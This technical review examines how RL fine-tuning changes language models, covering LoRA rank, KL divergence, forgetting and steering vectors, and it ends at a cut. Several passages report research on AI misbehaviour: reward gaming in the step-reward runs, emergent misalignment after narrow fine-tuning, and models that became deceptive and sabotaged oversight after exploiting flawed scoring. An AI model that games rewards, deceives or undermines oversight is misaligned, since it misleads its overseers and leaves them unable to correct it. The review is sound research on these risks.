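If the amount of information in the reward determines how large an adapter must be, more informative rewards should require higher ranks. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested this with 54 runs on a 1.7-billion-weight model. The runs covered five adapter ranks and full fine-tuning, with three kinds of reward: a reward for the final answer, a reward for each reasoning step, and a reward for each token based on a larger model's probabilities.

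| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each reasoning step (peak) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5%. Rank-1 updates did about as well as full fine-tuning with every reward, and Gernitis concludes that the capacity prediction is false.

That conclusion is too strong. Each run used only 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million numbers and might store two million bits, at the two bits per number that Thinking Machines cite from earlier work. Even the richest reward may therefore have supplied only just enough information to fill the smallest adapter. The tests also used only 100 problems, so they could easily miss a difference of several points.

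The final-answer runs are more informative than the comparison between rewards, because they provided at most 1,600 bits of information and still raised accuracy by about 17 points with a rank-1 adapter. Very little information can improve accuracy substantially when the starting model can already solve many of the problems some of the time.

### Rebuilding the trained model

The information argument holds for full fine-tuning as well as for adapters. Suppose someone has the starting model, the training program with its list of problems, the random seed, and a record of which answers passed. They don't need the answer key or the trained weights. They can run the program again, let it sample the same answers, and give each one its recorded reward. If the computation is exactly repeatable, they end up with the same trained model:

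$$\theta_N = f(\theta_0, s, r_1, \ldots, r_N),$$

where θ₀ is the starting model, s is the seed, r₁ to r_N are the rewards, and f is the training program.

The record of rewards for the MATH run takes up 40 kilobytes, while the trained weights take up 16 gigabytes. The list of problems may be longer than that record, but it is tiny compared with the weights. The trained model therefore has a short description relative to the starting model, even if every weight has changed and the update has full rank.

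A short description of an update doesn't guarantee that a small adapter will work. A few lines of code and a seed can completely describe random noise added to all 8 billion weights, but that update would have full rank and no small adapter could reproduce it exactly. If the description has fewer bits than the adapter has trainable numbers, that shows only that the adapter might have enough capacity. Experiments are needed to determine whether the adapter can represent a good solution and whether training can find it.

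SFT can also have a short description. If a model writes its own SFT examples and an automatic check discards the wrong ones, the same kind of record is enough to reconstruct the result. SFT on outside text needs a longer description because it has to include the text. So does RL on agents that read web pages or use other tools, because a replay would need everything those tools returned.

Most importantly, the argument applies equally to good and bad things a model might learn. With the starting model, program and seed fixed, 320,000 pass-or-fail rewards can lead to at most 2^320,000 different trained models. This limits how much the rewards can determine, but still allows an enormous variety of behaviour. If a model already represented a thousand possible goals, ten bits would be enough to specify any one of them.

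In some of Gernitis's runs, even a rank-1 adapter learned to game the reward. A model set the reward for each reasoning step by judging whether it looked promising, and the program added up these rewards in a way that favoured answers with more steps. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to about zero as the models wrote more and more steps and ran out of space before giving a final answer. The same thing happened at every rank and in full fine-tuning.

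### When larger adapters fail

More trainable numbers can make RL much worse. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems with adapters of eight different ranks:

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Accuracy | Effective rank of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.9 million | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% | 4.7 |
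| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 87.2 million | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% | 18.0 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed, so this is further evidence that rank 1 can be enough. A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse between ranks 64 and 128 must come from the training process, not a lack of capacity.

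The full sweep used only one seed. A second seed gave nearly the same result at rank 64 (73.8%) and again ended near zero at rank 256. With 128 answers per batch instead of 64, the rank 64 run collapsed too.

Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same starting model. They tuned the learning rate for each set-up, while Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for every rank. Their recipe also seems to have been close to unstable, since every method collapsed when the learning rate stayed constant instead of falling over time. The result is therefore evidence that high ranks can be risky under one recipe, but it does not establish a general limit between 64 and 128.

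Kazakov and Javat also compared LoRA with two other adapters, DoRA and QuanTA. DoRA separates the size of each column of a weight matrix from its direction and applies a low-rank change only to the direction. QuanTA builds its update by combining several small arrays, so the update can have very high rank with few trainable numbers. Over three seeds, DoRA averaged 74.4%, QuanTA 75.1% and full fine-tuning 73.2%. Both adapters reached 84.0% with the first seed, well above full fine-tuning, but runs of the same method differed by up to 21 points, so no method was clearly best. QuanTA's results do show that a successful update can need few trainable numbers without having a low rank.

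### When small adapters fall short

Most of the evidence for tiny adapters comes from maths, and small adapters don't always match full fine-tuning on other tasks. When Kazakov and Javat trained the same model on logic puzzles, a rank-8 LoRA adapter scored 11.8% on new puzzles, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning and 20.6% for QuanTA. They ran each method only once and did not tune the learning rate separately for LoRA, but the gap is large enough to be worth testing again.

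In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the blogger kalomaze found that the rank needed depends on the task. When the task was sorting names alphabetically over several turns, a rank-1 adapter did nearly as well as full fine-tuning. On a harder task, putting shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps. The gaps were even wider on maths problems that needed long answers.

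The effect of rank may be smaller than it appears in these runs. Kalomaze divided the adapter's output by the square root of its rank, rather than by the rank, as is usual. Thinking Machines argue that the usual scaling makes the first steps about the same size at every rank. If so, kalomaze's scaling made the first steps at rank 64 about eight times as large as those at rank 1, which could explain why rank 64 learned faster. Kalomaze also notes that the low-rank runs were still improving when they ended.

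In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion weights for at most 24 hours on a single GPU. Rank 8 produced little improvement, while rank 256 helped some models and damaged others that had already specialised in maths or reasoning. The entropy of the models' outputs changed up to three times as much at rank 256 as at rank 8, so the higher-rank runs may have changed the models more in the time available. Without a comparison with full fine-tuning or longer runs, it is similarly unclear whether rank 8 was too small or only needed more training time.

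Part of the gain in these short runs could also come from models learning to write shorter answers. DeepScaleR improved the most, from 28.9% to 40.0% on a 30-problem competition. Its developers had trained it to write long answers, but Khan and colleagues gave it a much tighter length limit, and they suggest it may have learned to be more concise.

### A small solution is not necessarily the one training finds

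A developer who trains only a small adapter gets an update with few free numbers by construction. Full fine-tuning that reaches the same score doesn't necessarily find a similarly small update, because different weights can produce equal scores. The full updates in earlier experiments had nearly full numerical rank and, in float32, changed almost every weight.

When Kazakov and Javat raised the adapter rank from 1 to 64, the effective rank of the update rose from 1.0 to 13.8, but accuracy didn't improve. Training spread the update over more directions even though one per matrix was enough. The full updates that Cai and colleagues studied also had a higher rank than necessary.

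TinyLoRA also gives reason to doubt that full training finds the small solution. It changes each weight matrix only within its two strongest singular directions, while ordinary RL updates lie mostly outside the principal directions. PiSSA adapters, which start from the principal directions, were often unstable in RL. The 13-number solution therefore achieves most of the reward in a part of weight space where unrestricted RL makes relatively little of its change.

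## How far behaviour moves from the starting model

The smallest-modification hypothesis does badly when change is measured in weights, because RL changes more weights than it needs to, in more directions than it needs to. It does better when change is measured by the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL learns a new task with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model than SFT does, and with less damage to the model's other abilities. They argue that RL is biased towards the closest of all the policies that solve the task, which they call RL's Razor. Later experiments mostly confirm that RL stays closer to the starting model than SFT does, but there is much less evidence that it stays as close as it could while still solving the task.

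### Forgetting in RL and SFT

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested abilities the training had not targeted, using six benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. The RL reward was based only on success or failure, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

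A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a fair comparison needs models that perform equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and looked for the least forgetting at each level of performance on the new task. As that performance improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. Increasing model size did not remove this trade-off, which appeared with SFT on the chemistry task at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

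The learning rate is a less likely explanation here than it was for sparsity, because the ranges for RL (1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵) and SFT (1×10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁵) overlapped. The choice of SFT examples matters more. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and both probably write very differently from a small Qwen model.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

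| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
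| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL with GRPO forgot less than SFT in all six rows, but SFT learned more of the new task in three of them. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in open-ended conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, while after RL it was 42.0%. The SFT model had probably started treating every request like a puzzle, and may not have lost its underlying ability to hold a conversation.

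RL can also cause forgetting. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads both images and text on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. But with ReMax, another RL algorithm, the model's score on a hard general-knowledge test dropped from 47.5% to 35.4%, not far from the 30.6% it scored after SFT.

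This comparison also favours RL because SFT used a learning rate ten times higher and RL learned much less on at least one task. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO reached only 41.3%.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to find out what kind of change goes with forgetting, so they built an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. In ParityMNIST, a network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. As in many language tasks, very different policies can achieve perfect accuracy.

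The researchers first trained a three-layer network to label each digit with any digit of the same parity and to recognise items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, using either RL or SFT, and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell. RL rewarded any label of the right parity, while SFT used an arbitrary choice among the correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

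With about 500 runs per method, they checked how well different measures of change predicted the forgetting. They fitted a quadratic curve for each measure:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
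| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The RL and SFT runs all fell on the same KL curve, regardless of which arbitrary labels SFT used. Sparsity and rank did not explain the result, since the sparsity came from rounding and all the updates had full rank. Surprisingly, KL measured only on digits predicts the damage to clothing recognition.

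The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise. Chen and colleagues tested the same relationship on their own models and found a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

In two of their runs with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the run with the much larger KL caused far less forgetting. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles moved the model by a KL of 34.9 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 0.9 points. SFT on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions moved it by only 3.0 and lowered those scores by 14.0 points. Comparing KL across tasks is a harsh test, because longer answers leave more room for divergence. But KL can also rank runs wrongly within one task. When a small Llama model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own answers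 gave a lower KL than SFT on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). KL predicts forgetting better than any measure of weights does, but not reliably enough for the relationship to be called a law.

The most interesting ParityMNIST result for the smallest-modification hypothesis is that an "oracle" version of SFT forgot less than RL did. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the label probabilities that stayed closest to the starting network's while always giving a correct label, then drew the SFT labels from them. In another test, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the answers a model is trained towards matter more than whether the training uses RL or SFT. The oracle's advantage also suggests that RL had not found the closest solution.

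### What keeps RL close

RL differs from SFT in using the model's own answers and in learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features by training on the chemistry task in four ways:

| Method | Whose answers? | Learns from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model's own | yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model's own | no |
| SimPO | other models' | yes |
| SFT | another model's | no |

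1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a coefficient of 1 and wrong ones 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model keeps generating during training. Like GRPO, it produced a small KL and little forgetting. SimPO, which trains a model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, behaved like SFT. On-policy data therefore accounts for most of the difference between GRPO and SFT, at least on this task.

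Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method without GRPO's group comparison, gave smaller gains but caused similarly little forgetting in most cases.

They also found that SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched the usual gains with little or no forgetting.

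Lai and colleagues explain RL's advantage differently. In GRPO, a prompt produces no update if all the sampled answers earn the same reward, so prompts that the model already answers reliably, or cannot yet answer at all, don't change it. SFT keeps training the model towards the given answer in both cases. They present this as an interpretation of their experiments, not a proof.

One objection is that 1–0 Reinforce keeps updating on prompts that the model always gets right, and it forgot no more than GRPO. However, those updates cancel out on average. If every answer to a prompt earns 1, the expected policy gradient is

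$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The cancellation works only when the answers come from the current model. The two explanations are therefore closer than they look: on-policy sampling is what makes the updates selective.

Lai and colleagues' follow-up fits their account less well. Before training on each task, they removed the problems on which the model earned no reward. If such problems contribute only noise, removing them should do no harm, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Some of the removed problems would probably have become solvable during training.

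### The theorem behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for expecting RL to stay close. It starts from rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones. Let p be the model's distribution over answers, S the set of correct answers, and p(S) their total probability. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

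$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S),$$

where p(·|S) is the model's distribution after discarding wrong answers. The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p(·|S). Rejection sampling therefore gives the closest distribution that is always correct. That is the lemma.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.3, another correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Discarding the wrong answer leaves A with 0.75 and B with 0.25, and the KL divergence from the starting model is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. SFT on examples that always give B would also produce a perfect score, but the KL divergence would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, which is two and a half times as large.

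The theorem extends this to training. It describes a procedure that repeats two steps. The first discards the wrong answers from the current policy, and the second finds the policy closest to the result among those that the model can represent. Under certain conditions, the policy gets ever closer to the solution of

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \Pi \ \text{ and } \ \pi \in P^*,$$

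where P* is the set of policies that always earn the reward and Π is the set that the model can represent. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that policy-gradient training is equivalent to this procedure. If so, RL reaches the closest policy that solves the task, even without a KL penalty.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

The equivalence holds only for the direction of a single gradient step. The theorem requires the second step to reach the closest representable policy, or to have errors whose sum over all of training is finite. An ordinary policy-gradient step only moves toward that policy, and the target changes before the next step.

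The example with A and B is enough to show that this matters. Suppose the model has one adjustable score, or logit, for each answer, and exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. With learning rate η, one exact policy-gradient step changes the logit of answer i by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(R_i - \bar R),$$

where R̄ is the average reward, here 0.4. The logit of A rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18η and the logit of B by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06η. A started out three times as likely as B, and the closest perfect policy would keep that ratio. The gradient step widens it.

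The gap keeps growing as training continues. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps until 99% of answers are correct, A ends up with about 95% of the probability and B with about 4%, at a KL of 1.02. The closest policy with the same accuracy gives A 74% and B 25%, at a KL of 0.86. With endless training, B would disappear and the KL would approach 1.20. So plain policy gradient stays much closer to the starting model than SFT on B alone, but it moves further than the same accuracy requires and loses variety that the reward does not penalise.

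Practical algorithms depart further from the theorem. GRPO runs often take several gradient steps on each batch of sampled answers, so the answers gradually become off-policy. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that clipping then removes the contributions of many unlikely tokens. This changes which tokens dominate the update and can shift its direction away from the on-policy gradient.

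The conditions on the set of policies are also hard to meet. The proof assumes an exponential family, in which the logarithms of the probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this property, which may prevent exact convergence to the closest policy. Taken literally, the conditions also conflict, because the proof assumes that the policies give every answer some probability, while a policy that always earns the reward gives wrong answers zero probability. The theorem therefore makes sense only as a statement about a limit that training approaches.

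The theorem also requires a reward of exactly 0 or 1. With partial credit, RL can make the best answers less likely even as the reward rises. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give an example where the starting model produces an optimal answer at least one time in six. Training with exact-gradient REINFORCE lowers that probability almost to zero, and it can take exponentially many steps to recover.

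A small example shows how this can start. Suppose the best answer has probability 0.05 and reward 1, a decent answer has probability 0.6 and reward 0.9, and a bad answer has probability 0.35 and reward 0. The decent answer's logit rises about nine times as fast as the best answer's because the decent answer is much more common. After a small step, the expected reward is higher but the best answer is less likely than before. This cannot happen with a single prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, because the expected reward is then the probability of a correct answer.

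The theorem is about minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀), but the forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π), was the better predictor of forgetting. If the starting model sometimes gave wrong answers and the trained policy never does, the forward divergence is infinite. In the example with A and B, suppose their ratio stays at 3 to 1 while the probability of the wrong answer falls from 1% to 0.1%. The reverse divergence rises only from 0.86 to 0.91, but the forward divergence rises from 2.09 to 3.47. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to the forward divergence, though the mismatch may not matter much in practice, because the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in ParityMNIST.

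### Adding a KL penalty

Some RL runs do penalize the model for moving away from where it started. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

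$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward. Answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, and an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero however much reward it would earn.

In the example with A and B, a KL penalty of β = 1 gives A 48%, B 16% and the wrong answer 36%. Reducing β to 0.25 gives 73%, 24% and 3%. As β shrinks towards zero, A and B approach the 75% and 25% given by the lemma. With this penalty, the smallest-modification hypothesis is true of the optimum by construction, because no other policy with the same expected reward has a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

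Training may not reach this optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that the collapse they describe can happen with a KL penalty of any strength. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy also allows the best answers to become very rare during training.

Their remedy is to measure the KL penalty against the most recent policy instead of the original one, π₀, and to keep updating this reference. With exact optimisation, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β), so after k rounds the policy is proportional to π₀·exp(kR/β). These k rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty k times weaker. Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek's GRPO among the methods that use such resets, so a KL penalty in a training recipe does not guarantee that the final model stays close to the starting one.

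### How many token choices change

A KL value for whole answers does not show where the two models disagree. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-weight base model with two RL versions at every position of the RL models' answers to competition maths problems. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that cannot exceed ln 2.

The GRPO-trained model's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of token positions. For the model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, the figure was more than 83%. SFT on the same base model changed predictions at far more positions. The RL changes were largest on average near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. DAPO sometimes changed predictions that the base model had been confident in, so RL does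 more than settle choices that were already close.

Akgül and colleagues found a similar pattern in four pairs of smaller models. RL changed the most likely token at only about 1% to 4% of positions. Where it did, the new top token was nearly always among the starting model's five most likely tokens, and on average it had ranked about second.

They also let the starting model write answers and replaced its token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement produces the RL model's own answer. The more informative result is that random substitutions at the same positions did not help. Replacing tokens only where the starting model was uncertain, without checking whether the RL model disagreed, recovered much or all of the gain by changing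 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens.

A second paper by the Qwen Pilot Team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), avoids the built-in match because its models sample tokens at random. Replacing about 10% of the base model's tokens was enough to match the RL model when the replaced tokens were ones that RL had made much less likely. Choosing positions by KL divergence or by the base model's uncertainty took more replacements, and choosing them at random worked much worse.

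All these experiments support the view that RL on maths mostly redirects a model at a few decisive points, but they don't show that the overall change in behaviour is small. The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so an average of 0.001 per token adds up to 5 over 5,000 tokens. At that value, a typical answer from the RL model is about 150 times as likely under the RL model as under the starting model. Changing a single token near the beginning can also lead to a completely different solution, even if the two models would agree on almost every later token after that change.

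### Divergence and adapter rank

Restricting RL to a low-rank adapter seems to limit how far behaviour moves. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 3 billion weights on reasoning tasks and found that higher-rank adapters diverged further from the starting model. Leaving out the KL penalty did not reduce accuracy. They also derive an upper limit on the KL divergence for a simplified one-layer model, and this limit depends on the rank. An upper limit does not determine how far training will actually move a model, and they describe their short experiments as exploratory.

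If the pattern holds up, it is evidence against the KL version of the smallest-modification hypothesis. A high-rank adapter can represent every low-rank update, so at a given reward its closest solution must be at least as close to the starting model as a low-rank adapter's. If training reliably found the closest solution, it would therefore not move the model further as the rank increased. This argument assumes equal rewards, but higher-rank adapters might have diverged more because they learned more in the time available. Measuring KL at matched reward across a range of ranks would test the hypothesis directly.

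## Whether a small change in weights is a small change in behaviour

A small weight change, ΔW, can change a model's behaviour a lot. A single rank-1 adapter can make a helpful assistant give harmful answers to harmless questions, and RL that trains only a few thousand parameters can more than double a model's maths score. Edits this small can work because the starting model already contains most of the capabilities and behaviours they bring out. The size of ΔW therefore can't replace measuring KL divergence, which requires running the original and updated models on a chosen set of prompts.

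### Why a small edit can have a large effect

Consider a network whose output is

$$f(x) = a(x) + c\,\max(0, b)\,h(x).$$

Here a(x) is its usual behaviour, h(x) is another behaviour it can compute, and b and c are weights. If b is −0.01, the second term is zero for every input, so testing the network would not reveal h. Raising b to 0.01, a change of only 0.02 in a single weight, adds 0.01c·h(x). If c is 1,000, that is 10·h(x), which could easily outweigh a(x).

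Gradient descent could not adjust this switch, because the gradient for b is zero while b is negative. But real networks have many partly open switches, which training can adjust.

For a given network and a limited range of inputs, the norm of a weight change puts an upper bound on its effect, but the bound is too high to be useful. If each of 48 layers can double a disturbance, the disturbance can grow by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, by the time it has passed through all of them.

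A large change in weights can also leave behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues rotated attention matrices in matching pairs, which changed many weights but left the model's computation the same.

### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

The clearest real case of a small change in weights causing a large change in behaviour is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

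Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using supervised training rather than RL. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training on the bad advice began.

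The rank-1 adapter had few trainable parameters, but its norm was not necessarily small. Its scaling factor α/r was 256, compared with 2 in the rank-32 version of the experiment.

Rao and colleagues also found that the effect depends on superficial features of the data. Forty examples of good advice seemed to cure the model and protect it from further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, further bad advice could make the model misaligned again. The model also showed no strong change on a standard test of compliance with harmful requests, so the change was narrower than "broadly misaligned" might suggest.

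RL can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. In many runs the model became misaligned on unrelated questions, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. They argue that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, because a reward carries much less information than a set of written examples, and that the model may already represent it. This set-up is artificial because it rewards bad answers on purpose. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

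Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model. It breaks a layer's activations (the numbers passing through the network) into features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the activations at one layer made the original GPT-4o misaligned without changing any weights, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

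Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such directions exist before the harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model's activations produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

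Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention was not a precise way to block misalignment. The directions may also come from the model's earlier instruction training rather than pretraining. Still, these results explain how a rank-1 edit can have such broad effects, because it only needs to activate something the model already uses in many contexts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the starting model's activations on a test question help predict how aligned its answer will be after the narrow fine-tuning.

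A change that is easy to make can still be hard to undo by editing the weights. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the disposition out of the weights after training, and none of them removed it.

### Reasoning gains from a few vectors

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, provide the best comparable evidence from RL. They froze every weight and trained only steering vectors, lists of numbers that they added to the activations at the end of each layer. Each vector is the same for every prompt and token. The table gives average scores on six maths tests.

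| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, sampling at random | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Starting model, always choosing the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| RL on steering vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| RL on all weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The steering vectors almost matched full RL, even though they left every weight matrix unchanged. RL probably achieves some of its gain by making the model less random. The trained models sampled their answers at random, and making the starting model choose its most likely token closes about a third of the gap to the trained model for Qwen and two thirds for Llama.

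One vector was often nearly enough. In the Qwen model, a vector of 3,584 trainable numbers scored about 40 when placed at one of the best layers. A vector at the last layer scored 29.4, and its effect is easy to interpret because no later layer processes it. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the starting model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

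The vector at the second-to-last layer did more. It worked mainly through the final layer's feed-forward part and made the model more likely to choose words that continue the work, such as "calculations" where it might otherwise have written "solution".

A vector's effect also depends on the model it is applied to. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved that model and made a related one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worse.

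*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) used supervised training on 1,000 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 to fit rank-1 adapters to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model had weights. They raised its score on competition problems from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for full fine-tuning. On two other tests, they recovered 86% and 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

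A rank-1 adapter reduces its input to a single number before producing an output, so researchers can see what activates each one. Some of the adapters were activated by mathematical symbols, and one was consistently activated by the word "Wait". Removing the adapters from the feed-forward matrices did more damage than removing those from attention. Attempts to steer the model with individual adapter directions were inconclusive, so researchers have a clearer picture of what activates these adapters than of what each one does.

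Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when they added it to a version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Adding it to the base model itself did not cause backtracking. The direction therefore existed before the reasoning training, but training changed how the rest of the network used it. The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was often present without backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it.

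RL or SFT may do more than activate behaviour the model already has. A starting model can represent a concept without having the behaviour that later depends on it, so finding the representation before training does not establish that the behaviour was already there.

### Equal scores can hide different changes

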